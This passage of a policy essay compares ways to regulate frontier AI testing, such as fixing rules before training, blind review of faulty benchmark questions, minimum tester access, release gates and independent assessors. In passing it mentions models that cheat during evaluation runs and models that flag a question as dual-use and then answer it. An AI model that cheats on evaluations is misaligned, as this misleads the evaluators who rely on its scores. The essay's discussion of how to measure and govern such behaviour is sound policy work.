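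An AI law could work the same way with shorter periods. Suppose the rules in force when training starts apply for nine months. The hypothetical developer from earlier started training on 1 December, so the protocol and thresholds of that day would apply to any release before 1 September. If the release slipped to 1 October, the developer could choose the rules of any date from 1 January onwards. It would always know which rules it had to meet, but it couldn't keep using old rules by delaying its release.

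When an aircraft has a novel or unusual feature that the rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), these must make the aircraft as safe as the ordinary rules would. This approach is harder to apply to AI. An aircraft designer chooses the novel features and can tell the FAA about them years ahead. But Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that AI developers often learn what a model can do only after training or even deploying it. A regulator would then have to write the special conditions in the few weeks before release, possibly when the model's results are already known.

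The rule for modified aircraft may be more useful. A neighbouring section of the eCFR requires a changed design to meet the rules in force when the maker applies for the change, with some exceptions. In AI, a similar rule would stop a developer from staying under the old rules by calling every new model an update.

### Fixing the plan while the results are hidden

Medical researchers can often analyse a trial in several reasonable ways, and one of them may make the drug look better than the others do. *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), from ICH, the international body that harmonises rules for medicines, therefore calls for the trial's protocol to include the main features of the analysis. The details can go in a separate plan. *Statistical Analysis*, a page of the UK's Clinical Trials Toolkit, advises researchers to finalise that plan before they learn who received which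 treatment (unblinding).

Researchers can therefore settle the details after the trial has started. ECRIN's *ICH Statistical Principles for clinical trials E9*, a summary by a European research network, lists among the steps in reporting a trial a "blind review", in which researchers look at the data with the treatments hidden. They can notice faulty measurements and adjust the plan without knowing whether an adjustment will make the drug look better.

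AI evaluators could use blind review to find broken questions without being free to choose the score they want. Reviewers would receive answers from several models, mixed together with the models' names removed, and mark the faulty questions before anyone calculated a total. They could use the same process to decide how to count runs in which a model cheated.

The blinding would be weaker than in medicine, because a much stronger model would stand out even without its name, and reviewers who know the field may recognise a model by its style. Evaluators also look for dangers nobody has thought of, whereas a trial usually has one main question. But trial reports can include unplanned analyses, which researchers interpret separately from the planned ones. Scale could have reported, as an unplanned analysis, that models flag a chemistry question as dual-use and then answer it, and made this a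 planned measure in the next version.

### A finished standard and a 348-day wait

FIPS 140-3 is the US standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. Accredited laboratories test each module against it, and NIST and its Canadian partner then check the laboratory's report. The standard is final long before a product arrives, so the earlier countdown implies there should be little delay.

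CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reports that NIST's 30 most recent validations took 348 days on average. A company releasing a model every 75 days, OpenAI's latest pace, would release four more models in that time.

A new version of a product can be ready before the old one is certified, as happened with the programming language Go. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, Go's cryptographic module joined the queue on 20 May 2025 and spent the first 200 days waiting for a reviewer. It was certified about 11 months after joining. Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026) notes that the certificate was for the module introduced with Go 1.24, and that the module for Go 1.26 was already awaiting certification by then.

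The queue has since shortened. Lawlor (2025), of the testing company Lightship Security, counted 236 modules in process in September 2025. NIST's *Modules In Process List* had 182 on 24 November 2026. Twelve of those were waiting for a reviewer, eight of them for no more than four weeks. The other four had been waiting since 2025, the oldest for 473 days. All four came from companies in the SK hynix group, so the cause may be specific to that group.

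NIST had earlier tried interim certificates, which lasted two years and gave less assurance because the review was less rigorous, according to atsec's *The NCCoE's Automation of the CMVP* (2024). Lawlor found that the measures hadn't shortened the wait much. NIST now hopes to cut the wait to days through automation. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that issues a certificate once a laboratory has submitted all the required evidence.

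An AI regulator would have some advantages over NIST's programme, because only a few companies train frontier models and automated benchmarks take days. But its work would be harder to automate. Someone has to judge whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help with a weapon, while software can check much of the evidence about encryption. Even with a finished standard, a regulator with too few staff could easily create a queue. Customers who may buy only approved models would then have to stay with an older one, even if the newer one had better safeguards.

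### Publish a rough version first

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, proposes writing standards the way technology companies write software, by publishing an early version, labelling it preliminary, trying it out and continuing to revise it. Karnofsky thinks a mature understanding of AI risks could take decades. For some risks, good evidence may not exist until there are models that clearly pose the danger, so waiting for it would mean starting to draft late.

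He also asks critics to complain less about missing rigour and more about companies that rarely revise these documents, or that never list and resolve the open questions.

One of his examples is Google DeepMind's safety framework, which the company published in early 2024 as an exploratory document that it expected to change. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that by summer 2026 the company had extended the framework to manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment. The index still recommends thresholds that outsiders can measure, and finds it unclear which internal body could stop a deployment against company leaders' wishes.

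Revision therefore made the framework broader, as Karnofsky hoped, but the company also weakened its pledge to pause. A company that may change its limits at any time can raise them just as a model approaches them. One remedy, based on the aviation rule, would be to apply stricter versions at once and looser ones only to models whose training starts after publication. The FAA also prevents selective updating by requiring a manufacturer that chooses to follow a later amendment to meet any others the FAA finds directly related to it.

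Rough rules can also spread before anyone improves them. Ziosi expects California's choices in carrying out SB 53 to affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad. That would be a good reason for the state to set a review date for each choice.

### Rules before training, questions afterwards

The regulator or developer could decide before training starts which risk to test for, which protocol to use and what threshold to apply. Testers could choose the secret questions much later, when they know more about what models of that generation can do.

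Belfield's plan includes a version of the early stage. A developer would submit a safety case for the training run, as OpenAI suggested two years later. The case would describe the capabilities the developer expects and its plans for testing. Independent assessors could then comment before the company spent money on training. Belfield's model is the nuclear power industry, where operators have to write safety cases.

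The later stage is the difficult one, because whoever picks the questions can make the threshold easier or harder to meet without changing the number. Scoring 50% on hard questions takes much more ability than scoring 50% on easy ones. Running a few older models on each new set of questions, as with any replacement test, would show whether it is about as hard as earlier sets, at least for similar models.

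Chance also affects whether a model reaches a threshold. Suppose safeguards are compulsory for models that score at least 50%, and testers draw 400 questions at random from a large bank. A model that would get 52% of the whole bank right has about a one-in-five chance of scoring below 50% on the 400 and avoiding the safeguards. Lowering the threshold to 45% would cut its chance of avoiding them to about 0.2%, but some models whose true level is below 50% would then get safeguards they may not need. The size of the margin below 50% depends only on the number of questions, so the people who set the threshold can choose it before they see any of the questions.

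### A legal minimum for the testers

A legislature could require developers to give independent testers at least the 20 business days in the EU's code. This would also help test writers, since they would know when the model was coming.

The extra three weeks would cost a developer that now allows five days up to $90 million, at the invented rate of $30 million a week. The cost falls if outside testing overlaps with the developer's own work. In the invented example, testers received the model on 1 April, more than six weeks before the release on 15 May. A minimum of 20 business days would have changed nothing in that case, and the developer would still have had too little time for repairs. If the law also reserved three weeks after testing for repairs and the decision, the developer would have had to hand over the model on 27 March, only five days earlier.

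A developer could still comply by handing over a version that refuses every dangerous question, so the four weeks should start only when testers have a working version without refusals. A tiny update doesn't need four weeks, so the law would also have to distinguish between new models and changes to old ones, and developers would argue about which group a model belongs in. The experience with cryptography suggests that government reviews also need a time limit, because without one a minimum of 20 days could become a wait of 348 days.

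### No release without a pass

Belfield's plan ends with what he calls release gate regulation, in which regulators would decide whether to authorise a potentially high-risk model based on independent tests. If the results weren't good enough, regulators could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Governments would enforce this by preventing any company that refused oversight from accumulating enough computer chips for a frontier training run.

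He expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what it costs to develop a model. The rules would apply only above a threshold of training compute, which few companies can reach, and then "only once or twice a year." He wrote this in September 2024. At OpenAI's latest release pace, a regulator would have to make nearly five decisions a year for that company alone, although several releases may build on the same training run. Waiting for the result may also account for most of a test's cost, and the cost of waiting depends more on the market than on the development budget.

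A release gate needs an agreed test, and most dangers don't have one. Belfield left the technical details to government institutes, NIST and the European standards bodies. Two years later there was still no harmonised standard for frontier models. A regulator without a trusted test would have to block every model or approve models on weak evidence.

A legislature could start with the few dangers that already have usable tests. For example, AISI's Zero Energy gives a fairly clear result for one kind of hacking. For other dangers, developers would only have to report their results until a test was ready. This would provide less protection than the full plan is meant to provide, but it would give test writers a reason to hurry, because their work would have an immediate legal effect.

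### One body to write, another to examine

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA both sets the standard for "covered" models and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside can catch errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. Agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision.

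Using assessors at the research centres could help a standard to be ready earlier, because they can't rely on the NSA staff's unwritten knowledge and would need written criteria before they start. The centres already have secure buildings, suitable staff and government contracts. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money.

The federation concedes that another step takes time and resources. The order allows the government at most 30 days with a model, so every day spent passing results between institutions leaves less time for testing. A more serious problem is that the centres would be independent of the developers but not of the government, since the Defense Department would designate them despite its legal dispute with Anthropic. Letting NIST designate them instead would partly address this problem. The proposal already gives NIST the related job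 of publishing criteria for the "trusted partners" who receive models early.

### The case against compulsion

Several of these proposals would have little effect on reluctant companies unless they became law. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) lists federal bills, state laws and calls from industry among recent proposals for outside assessment. It also explains how such laws can fail. A 2021 New York City law required audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully. A bad scheme can even protect AI companies more than the public, for instance if a company answers every complaint by pointing to its certificate.

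Karnofsky accepts that premature rules could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress, and thinks the same of premature pressure to follow voluntary standards. Legislators also change laws slowly. If a law had named one of the coding benchmarks that OpenAI later abandoned, developers would have had to keep reporting a score known to be wrong until legislators amended the law.

Compulsory tests can also favour large firms. Suppose compliance costs $5 million per model. That is 0.05% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 10% for one that earns $50 million. Large firms can also spare staff to help write the rules. Exempting small companies, as California does from its main duties through a revenue limit, solves much of the cost problem, but large firms would still have more influence over the rules.

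A licensing system gives officials power too. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to avoid any new regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a small set of companies. Belfield's chip rule would be a powerful tool of this kind. The export controls that took Anthropic's newest models offline show that the worry is plausible.

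Delaying a model's release does harm beyond lost sales. Until the model is approved, hospitals and laboratories can't use it, and security teams can't use it to look for weaknesses before criminals find them. The delayed model may also be safer than the one already on sale. A regulator could exempt updates that only strengthen safeguards, but it would have to check each update, because OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.2 Astra shows that a new version can refuse less reliably than the old one.

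Making American developers wait could also shrink their lead over foreign competitors, because an American law doesn't bind a Chinese company that publishes an open model on the internet. A one-month wait would use up half of a two-month lead, but only a twelfth of a one-year lead. Fist and colleagues regard the lead as useful for safety because it allows time to manage risks and gives the United States more influence in negotiations. They also want policies that don't systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories and countries.

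Belfield proposes letting countries import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their rules. That would give other countries a reason to regulate, but he expects such institutions to take years or decades to build. He also admits that the case for his plan would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power. For the next few years, then, a national mandate would have to work without much help from abroad.

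These are good arguments against a law that names a particular test or score. They are weaker against a law that requires time and access for testers, because those requirements don't go out of date when a benchmark does. They are also weaker against setting thresholds early, because a legislature that refuses to do so may end up writing rules in a hurry. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of deliberately slowing AI outweigh the drawbacks, but they still want the government to prepare now, partly by specifying the point at which AI that automates AI research would pose severe risks. They fear that without preparation, disruption could cause a political backlash and badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

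### Who would pay the examiners?

The table compares the five proposals.

| Proposal | Ready before testing starts | Hard to game | Funded | Binding on those who would not volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish rough standards and revise them | Yes, in rough form | No, if companies can loosen their own limits | By each company | No |
| Fix rules before training, choose questions later | Rules and thresholds are; questions depend on the test writers | Fairly, if testers check new questions on older models | No; each new set costs money | Only if a law requires it |
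| Minimum access window by law | No; it gives time to run a test but doesn't create one | Partly; the law must rule out versions that refuse everything | No | Yes |
| Release only after independent tests | Only for dangers that have a trusted test | Depends on the test; developers would have strong reasons to train for it | Partly; developers bear compliance costs | Yes |
| Separate the standard-setter from the assessor | More likely, since assessors need written criteria | Better than now, since outside experts can catch errors | Partly, through existing government contracts | Not under the current order |

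The first two proposals could start without a new law. The two that would bind everyone would not produce a good test on their own. A legislature that wanted a good test and rules that bind everyone would have to combine proposals, for example by requiring access and letting a technical body update the rules and questions.

Funding is a weak point in nearly every row. Koivula and Tlaie find an encouraging precedent in Germany, where a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and killed one person. Regular inspections were not yet common. Without waiting for a law or public money, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the TÜV system, which now covers products from cars to medical devices.

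But a factory owner whose boiler explodes loses the factory, so members had reason to pay for inspections of their own boilers. If a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital, most of the damage falls on the hospital, so developers have less reason than the factory owners had to found such an association by themselves, unless courts or insurers make them pay for harm to others.
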